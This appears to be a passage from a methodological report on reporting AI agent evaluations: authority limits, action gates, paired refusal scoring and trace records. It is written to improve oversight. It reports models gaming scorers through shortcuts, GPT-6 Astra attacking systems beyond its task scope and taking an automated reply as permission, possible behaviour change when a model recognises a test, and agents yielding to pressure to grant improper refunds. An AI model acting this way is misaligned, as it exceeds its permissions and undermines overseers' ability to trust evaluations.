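The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although all three use the same model, harness and tasks. Each treatment has a flaw. Counting shortcuts as failures suits a buyer who needs work done within the rules, but it may understate ability, because the model might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting them as successes measures how often the model satisfied the scorer by any means. Discarding them leaves several of the informative long tasks with no data, which is why that estimate has such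 a wide interval.

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR also believes that its harness prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model takes shortcuts. A time horizon for such a model should therefore be reported with the task rules and how violations were treated. Closing the shortcuts and rerunning the affected tasks would be better than choosing among the three calculations, because the new runs would show whether the model can do the work without shortcuts. The task suite also matters, since METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty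 and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### Why a refusal rate needs the permitted case

Evaluators can prevent forbidden actions by giving an agent very little authority, but the agent may then be unable to do its job. Of the 100 refund requests, 25 should be refused. An agent that refuses every customer and an agent whose account cannot pay would both have a perfect refusal rate, but neither would make any of the 60 refunds that customers are due.

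*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes authorization-paired evaluation to expose this. Each test unit pairs a prohibited use with an authorized use that the task requires, in the same scenario. The two uses may involve the same object under opposite permissions, or two objects of the same kind with different permissions. In the refund example, a pair could be two claims for an $80 lamp, one made 12 days after delivery and the other 45 days after. The tool, account and amount are the same, so the agent has to apply the 30-day rule to tell the claims apart.

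Let D be 1 if the prohibited use takes effect and 0 if it doesn't. Let A be 1 if the required use is completed and 0 otherwise. The score for the pair is

C = (1 − D)A

so C is 1 only if the system blocks the prohibited use and completes the required one. An agent that refuses everything has D = 0 and A = 0, and an agent that allows everything has D = 1 and A = 1. Both score C = 0. Evaluators must calculate C for each pair before they average, because separate averages don't show which successes belong together. If half the prohibited uses take effect and half the required uses are completed, C could average anywhere from 0 to 50%.

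The experiments tested systems of several agents that pass information to one another. In one, a filter that recognised sensitive data only by its type withheld most of the prohibited values, which would score well on a refusal test. But it never achieved C = 1, because it also withheld the authorised value of the same type. When the system identified the specific object and its permission, and software enforced the decision, C rose to about 99%. In 2,304 trials of that final version, no prohibited value left the system in its original form. This measure did not cover disguised or reworded values.

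Another experiment split a protected record among several agents so that no single message contained all of it. Zhang and colleagues kept the proposed actions and the policy fixed and changed only how much of the information the check could read.

| What the check could read | Prohibited actions that took effect | Required actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each message separately | 413 of 480 | 459 of 480 |
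| All messages together | 0 of 480 | 459 of 480 |

If each prohibited action is paired with one required action, these totals give an average C of between 10% and 14% when the check reads messages separately, and 96% when it reads them together. The 96% figure is exact because D is always 0, so C equals A. Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the check's read scope caused the difference. However, the fragments were built for the experiment, so 86% does not estimate how often such leaks happen in ordinary work.

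When models wrote the messages themselves, the agents recovered the protected record for a prohibited use in only 3 of 60 pairs, and the check blocked all three. But the agents completed the authorised use in only 15 of the 60 pairs. They were often unable to put the record together for anyone, so part of the apparent safety came from a lack of ability. A report that said only that nothing leaked would leave this out.

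A final test used 24 scenarios derived from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 received instructions to carry out both a legitimate task and a prohibited action. The prohibited action took effect in 21 scenarios without the control and in none with it. The benchmark's measure of useful work rose from 9 to 21 scenarios with the control, but the agent did not seem to become more competent, since the number of scenarios with exactly the required legitimate call stayed at 5. In one example, the agent created the right calendar event both times, but without the control it also forwarded a private email, which the benchmark counted against the legitimate task.

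These 24 scenarios show that the control can stop an action the agent attempts, but they don't measure how often agents attempt one unprompted. In preliminary tests, the attacks that come with AgentDojo produced no such actions from Sonnet, so the researchers had to design a stronger instruction.

### The refund agent with three payment accounts

Suppose the shop tests one model with three payment accounts, keeping the tools and the 100 requests the same. The first account can only view payments, the second can pay up to $100 in total on any order, and the third has no limit. Customers are due refunds on 60 of the requests, all for $100 or less. The agent should pay nothing itself on the other 40, which include 15 requests for more than $100 that an employee should decide. Any money the agent pays on those 40 counts as harm.

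| Payment authority | Highest possible success rate | Requests with a wrongful payment | Highest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| View only | 40% | 0 | $0 |
| Up to $100 per order | 100% | 0 to 40 | $4,000 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 to 40 | Whatever the account holds |

With the view-only payment account, the agent can still refuse 25 customers correctly and hand over 15 cases, but all 60 refunds fail. The highest possible score is then 40%, well below Study A's 82% and Study B's 64%. If the agent also cannot write to the customer database, the refusals fail too, since the policy requires a recorded reason, and the highest possible score falls to 15%. "Read-only" is therefore too vague unless the report names the system it applies to.

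The zero in the harm column is no evidence about the model, as with an agent that has no execute tools. A capped account can't make a $300 payment, so the absence of such payments is no evidence that the model respects the approval rule. Only the third account tests that directly. With the second account, evaluators would need to look at the requests that the payment service rejected.

A payment cap can improve the success rate. Suppose the agent wrongly tries to pay $300 in 6 of the 15 cases that need an employee. Without the cap, the payments go through and the agent fails all six cases. With the cap, the payment service rejects the call, and the agent may then hand the case to an employee and pass. The capped agent could score up to six points higher without understanding the policy any better.

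How the shop defines the cap also matters, because a limit of $100 per payment, rather than per order, would let the agent pay $300 in three instalments. A cap that is too low also causes failures. If Study B's account could pay only $50 per order and 18 of the 60 due refunds were larger, the agent could score at most 82%. If Study A's agent made all 18 refunds correctly, the difference in caps could explain the entire 18-point gap between the studies.

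### What to state

Most of these fields take a few words. The entries for task rules and violations belong in the same table as the technical limits, because readers need both to see where the agent could have broken a rule. For Study A, the table could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own service account, with the static role "refund clerk" |
| Credentials | One token, held by the harness. The model cannot read it |
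| Read scope | All orders in the test shop, and the refund policy |
| Write scope | Order status and notes. Refunds up to $100 per order in total, to the original card |
| Network reach | The shop's test services only |
| Duration | One run. The token expires when the run ends |
| Subagents | None |
| Effects | Resettable. The evaluators restore the database and payment ledger before each run |
| Task rules | The four rules of the refund policy, with the full text published |
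| Possible but forbidden | Refunds after 30 days, refunds above the price paid, and missing notes |
| Treatment of violations | Counted as failures, with the number of affected runs |
| Paired cases | 25 pairs of refund claims, alike except that the policy permits only one. Average C reported |

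## Gating policy: which actions are checked before they take effect

Suppose a customer asks for an $80 refund on a lamp 45 days after delivery. Study A's account can pay that amount, so its privileges won't stop the payment if the agent misreads the 30-day rule. A gate might stop it, because it checks each request separately and can consider the delivery date.

A gating policy sets the rules for checking an agent's actions before they take effect. With a gate in place, evaluators have to distinguish between attempted actions (those the agent requested), blocked actions (those the gate stopped) and executed actions (those that took effect). A scorer that checks only the final database measures executed actions.

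### The settings of a gate

Many gates check only some of an agent's actions. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested gates that intercept only tool calls that change data. If an agent looked up a stranger's order, such a gate would not check the lookup, so it could never appear among the blocked actions.

The information a gate receives also limits what it can decide. The classifier in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reads a tool's name, description and schema, but not the arguments of a particular call, so it can distinguish a payment tool from a search tool but not a $5 payment from a $5,000 one.

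The decision whether to allow an action may come from a fixed rule, a model or a person. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input, but someone has to anticipate the cases. A model can judge cases that nobody anticipated, but its version and prompt become part of the configuration. If a person decides, the report should describe what that person saw. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems, 12 of which leave at least some decisions to fixed code or the user.

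A gate can do more than allow or deny an action. If the refund agent requests $300, a gate could ask an employee and pause the run until the employee replies. It could also rewrite the request to $100, or defer it for later review while the agent continues. The scorer needs a rule for deferred actions, because a refund still waiting for approval has not reached the customer.

After a denial, the agent may receive a reason, a bare error message or nothing. An agent that gets only an error message may mistake the denial for a technical fault. In Im's strictest condition, the agent receives the objection and can revise its request, but the simulated customer never sees the rejected version.

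A gate also needs a default for when it times out or returns an unreadable answer. The gate in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) blocks the action, while Yan's software asks the user. A third option is to let the action through. The same agent produces different results under each default.

Many tests have no real person to ask, so the evaluators simulate the approver with a script. The report should give the script's replies in full, because a script that always approves makes the gate useless and one that always refuses makes some legitimate tasks impossible.

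### A rule in the prompt is not a gate

Evaluators may say that an agent ran "with the security policy" when they only added the policy's text to the prompt. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such text using 200 real security incidents from one financial organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each proposed a response plan for every incident, choosing from a catalogue of five actions in the prompt. The actions included isolating a computer from the network and restoring it to service. Both needed approval and were marked that way in the catalogue.

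Each model wrote two plans for each incident, one with the policy rules in the prompt and one without. A separate program, the verifier, then checked the plans against the same rules and removed any action that needed approval but had none on record. The models did not execute any actions.

| Model | Plans with a violation, no policy text | Plans with a violation, policy text in the prompt | Actions the verifier removed, without and with the text |
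|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% | 73 and 182 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% | 113 and 98 |

The same policy text raised Claude's violation rate by 51 points and lowered GPT's by 7. Barbieri and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the overall rates hardly changed when they repeated the evaluation three times. The verifier removed all 466 violating actions, whichever prompt the model had received. Policy text in a prompt can therefore increase or reduce the violations a model attempts, while a gate checks each attempted action before it takes effect.

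These violation rates depend heavily on how the study recorded approval. The incident records contained no approvals for restoring a computer, so all 431 proposals to restore one counted as violations, though an analyst might have approved some of them. Barbieri and colleagues also report that the verifier never removed a step that the human analysts had taken, but this follows largely from the set-up, because the analysts' records contained no restorations. The other 35 removals were isolations in incidents where the analysts had not isolated a computer.

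The verifier could defer these actions to an analyst instead of removing them. In a separate calculation, deferring them kept the same coverage of the analysts' steps but left more unnecessary actions in the plans. If a report says only that a gate "handled" 466 actions, readers can't tell whether it removed or deferred them.

### Attempted, blocked and executed actions

Let q be the share of an agent's requested actions that the policy forbids. Let r be the gate's recall, the share of those forbidden requests that it stops. The share of requests that are forbidden and still take effect is then

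executed violations = q(1 − r)

and the share that the gate correctly blocks is qr. Suppose one agent runs behind a gate and another runs without one.

| Agent | Forbidden attempts (q) | Gate recall (r) | Blocked violations | Executed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a gate | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Without a gate | 2% | None | 0% | 2% |

Suppose one agent attempts violations at a rate of 10% and a gate blocks 90% of them, so the agent executes violations at a rate of 1%. A second agent, tested without a gate, attempts and executes violations at a rate of 2%. If the report gives only executed violations, the first agent looks safer, even though it attempts five times as many and the second agent would execute only 0.2% behind the same gate. A buyer who will use the first agent with exactly this gate can rely on the 1% rate if the requests are similar, but a buyer who plans to use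 a different gate needs the 10% rate. The first agent executes fewer violations than the ungated second agent only if the gate blocks more than 80% of its attempts, since 10% × (1 − 0.8) = 2%.

The report should also state the unit in which it counts violations, such as requests or runs. If the refund agent requests the same forbidden payment three times in one run, that is three forbidden requests but only one run with a violation.

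**False blocks.** A gate can also stop actions that the policy permits. The false-block rate is the share of permitted requests that the gate stops. In the shop example, each due refund needs a payment and a note in the database. If the gate checks both and its false-block rate is 5%, both get through in 0.95² of cases, or about 90%. About six of the 60 due refunds then fail, assuming that the gate's errors are independent and the agent cannot recover from a block. With a false-block rate of about 16%, 18 refunds would fail. A gate with that rate could therefore explain Study B's entire 18-point deficit, even if the agents in both studies made the same requests.

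The number of blocked actions is a poor measure of an agent's behaviour for the same reason. Suppose a gate blocks r = 90% of forbidden requests and f = 5% of permitted ones. If 100 of 1,000 requests are forbidden, it blocks 90 of them and 45 permitted ones. If only 20 are forbidden, it blocks 18 of them and 49 permitted ones, so almost three quarters of the blocks are mistakes.

Letting fewer banned actions through often means interrupting more permitted ones, and vice versa. When Yan simulated a ban on each category of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the user was asked in uncertain cases, 11% of banned tools passed without review, but 7% of permitted tools triggered an unnecessary prompt or block.

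Jing and colleagues measured how often reviewers allow forbidden requests and block permitted ones by giving them the same operation with different evidence of permission. Their test had 80 permitted requests and 80 forbidden ones. With one review format, Qwen3.5-9B allowed 10 permitted requests and no forbidden ones. When the software forced its answer into a fixed structure, the model allowed 71 permitted requests and still no forbidden ones.

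The gate had perfect recall in both formats. In the original format, however, the software often could not read the model's answer, so it blocked the action by default. This accounted for 58 of the 80 blocked forbidden requests, and the model had correctly denied only the other 22.

Adding a second gate can cause a similar problem. On a separate set of 1,215 permission requests, the larger Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one. A second reviewer, which also had to approve, removed that error but rejected 171 permitted requests that the first had allowed.

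### Three gates on customer-service tasks

Im's November 2026 study tested whether gates reduce forbidden writes, meaning changes to the database in tasks where the agent should have made none. It used 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each attempted every task three times under four conditions, making 2,160 runs. A verifier, also GPT-4.1 mini, read the policy and checked each write before it took effect. The conditions differed in what happened when the verifier objected.

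| Condition | What follows an objection |
|---|---|
| No gates | The verifier is off |
| Verification | The software records the objection and the write goes ahead |
| Verification and correction | The agent can revise the write twice. If the verifier still objects, the last version goes ahead |
| Verification, correction and safe termination | The agent can revise the write twice. If the verifier still objects, the software blocks it and ends the run |

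Only the last condition can block a write outright. Verification alone does not count as a gate here because it cannot change what happens. Describing a setup only as "with verification" could therefore mislead readers.

Without gates, 60 of 540 runs (11.1%) contained a forbidden write. Of those, 58 were in the airline tasks, where the policy requires many more refusals. The following counts for all three gates come from Im's paired comparisons. A run's write decision is right if the agent changed the database when the task called for it and left it unchanged otherwise.

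| Tasks and model | Forbidden writes, no gates | Forbidden writes, all gates | Right write decision only without gates | Right write decision only with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4.1 | 27 of 150 | 27 of 150 | 21 | 14 |
| Airline, GPT-4.1 mini | 31 of 150 | 24 of 150 | 21 | 20 |
| Retail, GPT-4.1 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 17 | 4 |
| Retail, GPT-4.1 mini | 1 of 120 | 3 of 120 | 19 | 10 |

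Forbidden writes fell only from 60 to 54. The gates also seem to have stopped legitimate work, particularly for GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant after Im corrected for eight comparisons.

The effect was small partly because the strictest gate rarely blocked anything. Safe termination ended only 15 runs. Even if each of those runs had contained a forbidden write, ending them would have stopped at most a quarter as many forbidden writes as occurred without gates. In at least one of the 15, the software blocked a legitimate change to an order.

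Im traced that mistake to the verifier's input, a digest of the latest 20 messages with each message cut after 800 characters. If the digest was still longer than 6,000 characters, only the latest eight messages were kept. In the blocked run, the order's status came at character 950 of a tool result, so the verifier never received it and rejected the change five times. In another run, the digest no longer included the messages in which the customer proved her identity, and the agent gave up after three rejections. Retail tool results were more likely to be cut, since 59% of them exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% of airline results.

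Missing evidence explains why the verifier rejected valid requests, but not why it let forbidden ones through. Im confirmed the defect in two runs but did not measure its overall effect or repeat the test with a corrected digest. GPT-4.1 mini may also have been too lenient to be a good verifier, since it was very lenient when it judged completed runs. The study could have missed a modest benefit, because most of the forbidden writes came from the 50 airline tasks.

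### Why the judge missed forbidden writes

Im scored every run in four ways. The benchmark's own scorer compared the final database and the required actions with the correct answer. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and tool calls, and a second version of the judge also read the policy. The fourth method, the boundary evaluator, was a simple rule that checked whether the agent had made a write and whether the task called for one.

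The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs, but agreed with the benchmark's scorer on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the scorer failed. To find out whether the judge or the scorer was right, two people labelled 120 runs without seeing the automatic verdicts. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes and judged 55 runs correct in every respect. Im also tested stronger judges on these runs, giving each the full conversation.

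| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scorer | 0 | 9 |

Neither the policy nor the full conversation helped the weaker judges, so they did not miss the forbidden writes for lack of information. They tended to pass almost everything. In one example, the agent cancelled a reservation against the policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed the run. GPT-5.6 Sol did better without the policy. With it, the model caught all 11 forbidden writes but failed 40 of the 55 correct runs, so it had become stricter but no better at telling correct runs from incorrect ones.

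The boundary evaluator caught all 11 forbidden writes, but this is weak evidence of its overall accuracy because Im counted a write as forbidden only if the task expected none, which is exactly what the evaluator checks. Of the 53 runs in which the people found a wrong write decision, it caught 24, compared with 40 for the benchmark's scorer. The boundary evaluator mostly missed cases where the agent was supposed to write but got the content or timing wrong.

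The human labels have limits too. Im and a colleague did the labelling, and they often disagreed about policy compliance. Labelling every run compliant would have matched their final compliance labels at least as well as any evaluator did.

### Human approval in products and in an experiment

The name of a setting in a commercial agent may not describe what its gate does. Michael and Roesner tried the permission settings of five products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. All except ChatGPT's agent mode asked the user for approval at least some of the time. Agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

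With its "Needs approval" setting on, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and its log marked the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Codex had an option for automatic review by a model. It was off by default, and when on, it applied to every tool in the session.

These products may have changed since, and outsiders cannot inspect how they make their decisions. An evaluator who uses one should therefore test each permission setting before the runs and report what happened, along with the product's version and date.

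Even when a gate requires a person's approval, that person may allow an action that goes beyond the task. Yan compared three approval designs with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Some participants decided on every action. For others, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The remaining participants set a rule in advance for each of four categories of action: "allow", "ask" or "never".

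| Design | Participants | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when the participant was asked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 60% | 96 of 238 | 18.0 |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 54% | 142 of 308 | 10.0 |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 40% | 133 of 199 | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the advance rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The gap between advance rules and model review was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 excess actions that took effect under advance rules, participants had approved 133.

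In the second design, the model flagged all seven excess actions for every participant, but people then approved 46% of them. The whole gate's recall was therefore 54%, although the model's was 100%. At 54% recall, an agent with q = 10% would execute forbidden actions at a rate of 4.6%, which is higher than the rate for the ungated agent with q = 2%. A report should give recall measured after the final decision, including any decision by a person.

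These approval rates may not carry over to real work, because participants had no money or private data at stake. Yan also used the assigned task to decide which actions were excess, but some participants may have welcomed the extra help. All 31 people whose own rules triggered a prompt about calling the airport approved the call. Yan recruited some of the advance-rules group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar in the original randomised sample. The experiment compared whole designs, so it does not show why people with advance rules approved more.

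### A test with the developer's classifiers off

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a test of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. UK AISI describes such classifiers as mechanisms to prevent misuse, and they work as a gate when they block an action before it takes effect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in a simulation, the model attacked software outside the scope of its task. GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack in full in 29.2% of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

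Because AISI stated the setting, readers know that GPT-6 Astra did this with the classifiers off. They cannot infer how often the same attacks would succeed in the product customers use, because that depends on the classifiers' recall for these actions, which a test without the classifiers cannot measure. A recall of 90% would leave 2.9% of runs with a completed attack, and a recall of 50% would leave 14.6%. The test also does not show how much legitimate security work the classifiers would block. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, AISI said of an earlier test with classifiers off that these conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public".

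"Classifiers off" also leaves out how AISI simulated human approval. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. A refusal might have lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate but could not have changed theirs, so the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may depend on the reply AISI used.

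Unclear instructions do not fully explain the attacks, because a few still occurred after AISI rewrote the task to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, since the tasks and conditions were different.

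When the assigned task is an attack, a failed run with the classifiers on could mean that the model lacked the skill or that the classifiers stopped it. OpenAI says that AISI disabled them in an earlier test to measure underlying capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI again disabled the safeguards and models had to take control of a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

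The disabled safeguards were the developer's own. The simulated network still had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff to respond to an attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Evaluators who report that "safeguards were disabled" should state whose safeguards they were and which defences remained.

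### What to state

The report should give the counts of attempted, blocked and executed actions next to the settings, which requires a trace that records denied requests. For Study A, the entries could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Actions checked | Every `issue_refund` call. Notes and messages go through unchecked |
| Information | The full order record, the refund policy and the whole conversation |
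| Who decides | A second model, with its version and prompt published |
| Possible decisions | Allow or deny |
| After a denial | The agent receives the reason and can hand the case to an employee |
| No decision within 30 seconds | Deny, and count separately from other denials |
| Human approval | None during a run. `hand_over` ends the agent's part of the case |
| Forbidden refunds | 8 attempted, 6 blocked, 2 executed |
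| Permitted refunds | 60 attempted, 3 wrongly blocked, 57 executed |
| Gate failures | 1 of the 3 wrongful blocks was a timeout |

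## Trace schema: what the record of a run contains

Study A reports that its agent attempted eight forbidden refunds and that its gate blocked six of them. The final database contains only the two payments that went through, so the counts of attempted and blocked refunds have to come from the trace, the ordered record of the run. The trace can supply those counts only if its schema, which defines the events and fields in the record and what they mean, provides for blocked requests.

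A trace is the record of a run, and it differs from a transcript, a system log and a score. The UK AI Security Institute uses "transcript" for a log of the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. Such a log can leave out what happens between a call and its output, such as a gate's decision or the account the call used. A system log, such as a payment service's list of transfers, comes from software in the environment. It may cover every user of the service without linking any transfer to a step of a run. A score is the scorer's verdict, and very different traces can receive the same score.

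A schema needs to define its fields as well as name them, because readers can misinterpret the names. In the institute's security tests, the harness inserted a "user" message telling the model to continue whenever a response contained no tool call, so the number of user messages doesn't measure human help. The `submit` tool only checked proposed answers, but one model, which called it 60,000 times in 710 attempts, often used it to enter a refusal.

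### A minimum record

To recompute the counts of attempted, blocked and executed actions and check who acted, a reader needs at least these fields for each step:

| Field | Content | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step identifiers | The run, and the step's place in it | Steps from repeated runs get mixed up |
| Parent step | The earlier step that led to this one | A retry looks like a new decision |
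| Time | When the step began and ended | A slow gate looks like a slow model |
| Acting identity | The agent and the account it used | A subagent's actions look like the main agent's |
| Requested action | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Blocked attempts disappear |
| Gate decision and reason | Allowed, denied, changed, held or not checked; who decided, why, and under which policy version | A denial looks like a technical fault |
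| Executed action | The operation and arguments that took effect, or "none" | Nobody can tell that a gate changed the request |
| Observed effect | What changed in the environment, with a transaction number if there is one | A confirmation message passes for a payment |
| Errors | Failures of the tool, gate, harness or model service | A server fault counts as the model's mistake |
| Redactions | What the evaluators removed, and why | Removed data looks as if it never existed |

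For the run as a whole, the trace needs to include the configuration, the reason the run stopped and the scorer's decision. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also asks for the scorer's input and rubric, because scoring can introduce errors too. Rerunning a single step requires more, such as a saved copy of the environment.

### One refund request as a record

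If Study A's agent gets the $80 request that came 45 days after delivery, the trace of that run could look like this:

| Step | Parent | Time | Requested action | Gate decision and reason | Executed action | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10:02:11 | `look_up_order(5120)` | Not checked | As requested | Order returned |
| 2 | 1 | 10:02:14 | `read_policy()` | Not checked | As requested | Policy returned |
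| 3 | 2 | 10:02:19 | `issue_refund(5120, 80)` | Denied: 45 days since delivery, limit 30 | None | Ledger unchanged |
| 4 | 3 | 10:02:25 | `update_order(5120, refused, "Over 30 days")` | Not checked | As requested | Status and note saved |
| 5 | 4 | 10:02:29 | Message to customer | Not checked | As requested | Refusal sent |

The agent used the "refund clerk" account throughout, no step produced an error, and the evaluators removed the customer's name from step 1. The run passes, but an agent that applied the 30-day rule correctly from the start would leave the database in the same state and get the same score. Only step 3 distinguishes the two runs.

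Now replace the request, the gate decision and the executed action with a single field called "action". If the harness fills it with requests, the trace contains an $80 refund that never happened. If the harness fills it with executed actions, step 3 disappears. Either way, several measures become impossible to compute:

| Measure | From requests only | From executed actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions attempted | Yes | No |
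| Forbidden actions executed | No | Yes |
| The gate's recall | No | No |
| The gate's false-block rate | No | No |
| Requests the gate changed | No | No |
| New attempts after a denial | No | No |

If the trace recorded only executed actions, Study A could report only 2 forbidden refunds and 57 permitted ones. Three customers did not get the refunds they were due, and readers could not tell whether the agent never attempted those refunds or the gate blocked them.

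### When no record counts as no event

A program can count only the events that the harness recorded. Suppose Study B's agent also attempts eight forbidden refunds and its gate also blocks six, but its harness records only calls that reach the payment service. Study B then reports two attempts and Study A reports eight, so Study B's agent looks four times as careful even though both agents made the same number of attempts.

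The same problem affects checks of whether an agent followed a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows three verdicts on a record: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the question is "undecidable" from the record. The paper proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant step, the verdict is always "undecidable", however many events the log contains. Without a field for approvals, a $300 refund could be a violation or a payment that an employee approved. The *SOCpilot* study had this problem with its proposals to restore a computer.

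Nian and colleagues also distinguish actions that appear in the log from actions that a reader can reconstruct. A log entry for a database call without the query or the returned data scores well on coverage but is of little use to an investigator. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, a person approves a new version, and the agent sends it. If the log contains only the sent email, a reader can't tell whether the agent acted properly or tried to get round the check.

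Their measure of coverage cannot distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that nobody recorded, so they suggest explicit markers for the beginning and end of each phase. For the same reason, the refund trace has the entries "not checked" and "none" where a blank cell would be ambiguous.

The choice of toolkit can unintentionally create gaps in the trace. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) divides agent events into cognitive events such as a change of plan, actions, and coordination with people or other agents. The paper found that frameworks with callbacks, such as LangChain, make it possible to monitor all three, whereas wrappers around a model's API mainly expose actions. An agent built on such a wrapper could therefore appear never to change its plans.

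### What log analysis has found

Log analysis is the systematic examination of a run's inputs, the agent's actions and the outputs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot make credible claims about agents without it. An agent may pass by taking a shortcut, fail because the task is broken, or cause harm on the way to a correct result.

They tested this on the airline tasks of τ-bench, using runs from 13 agents. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed relatively often. Two models then read the prompt, the log, the agent's answer and the expected answer, and judged whether the run should have passed. Finally, people checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine expected answers conflicted with the policy, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

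Removing the 25 faulty tasks, half the benchmark, raised the average pass^5 (the chance of success in all five runs) from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so the average almost doubled mainly because there were half as many tasks to divide by. The logs therefore show that half the benchmark measured nearly nothing. Kirgis and colleagues describe the increase as capability that the benchmark had hidden, but the logs don't show how the agents would have done on corrected versions of those tasks.

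The logs also showed a difference between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

One objection to log analysis is that it usually relies on language models as judges and so brings back the errors it is supposed to find. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is easier than acting as an agent. Their figures support using models to shortlist faulty tasks but not to make the final decision. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that human reviewers considered faulty and 12 that they considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other.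 A separate manual review by Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25.

The UK AI Security Institute found a different fault in 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which had each attempted 71 security tasks ten times. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. These attempts had counted as failures in the pass rate, although the model had not tried to solve the tasks. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the institute and other evaluators on how to build and validate tools for finding such cases.

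### An audit of automatic labels

Evaluators usually use detectors instead of reading thousands of traces themselves. A detector is a program that gives a trace a label, such as "the agent verified its result". Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested how well such labels match the traces. They gave eight models arithmetic word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value in 15% of calls. Each model attempted 500 problems twice. The traces recorded both the value that the calculator returned and the correct one.

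Models often corrected an error without any visible check. If the calculator returned 29 where the correct value was 30, a model might continue with 30. One detector correctly reported that the error had not spread, while another detected no verification. These quiet replacements made up 10% of the decidable errors for nemotron-3-ultra and 85% for Mistral-Large-3. The exact shares are uncertain because the detector finds quiet replacements partly by searching for keywords and missed 29% to 50% of those that human annotators identified.

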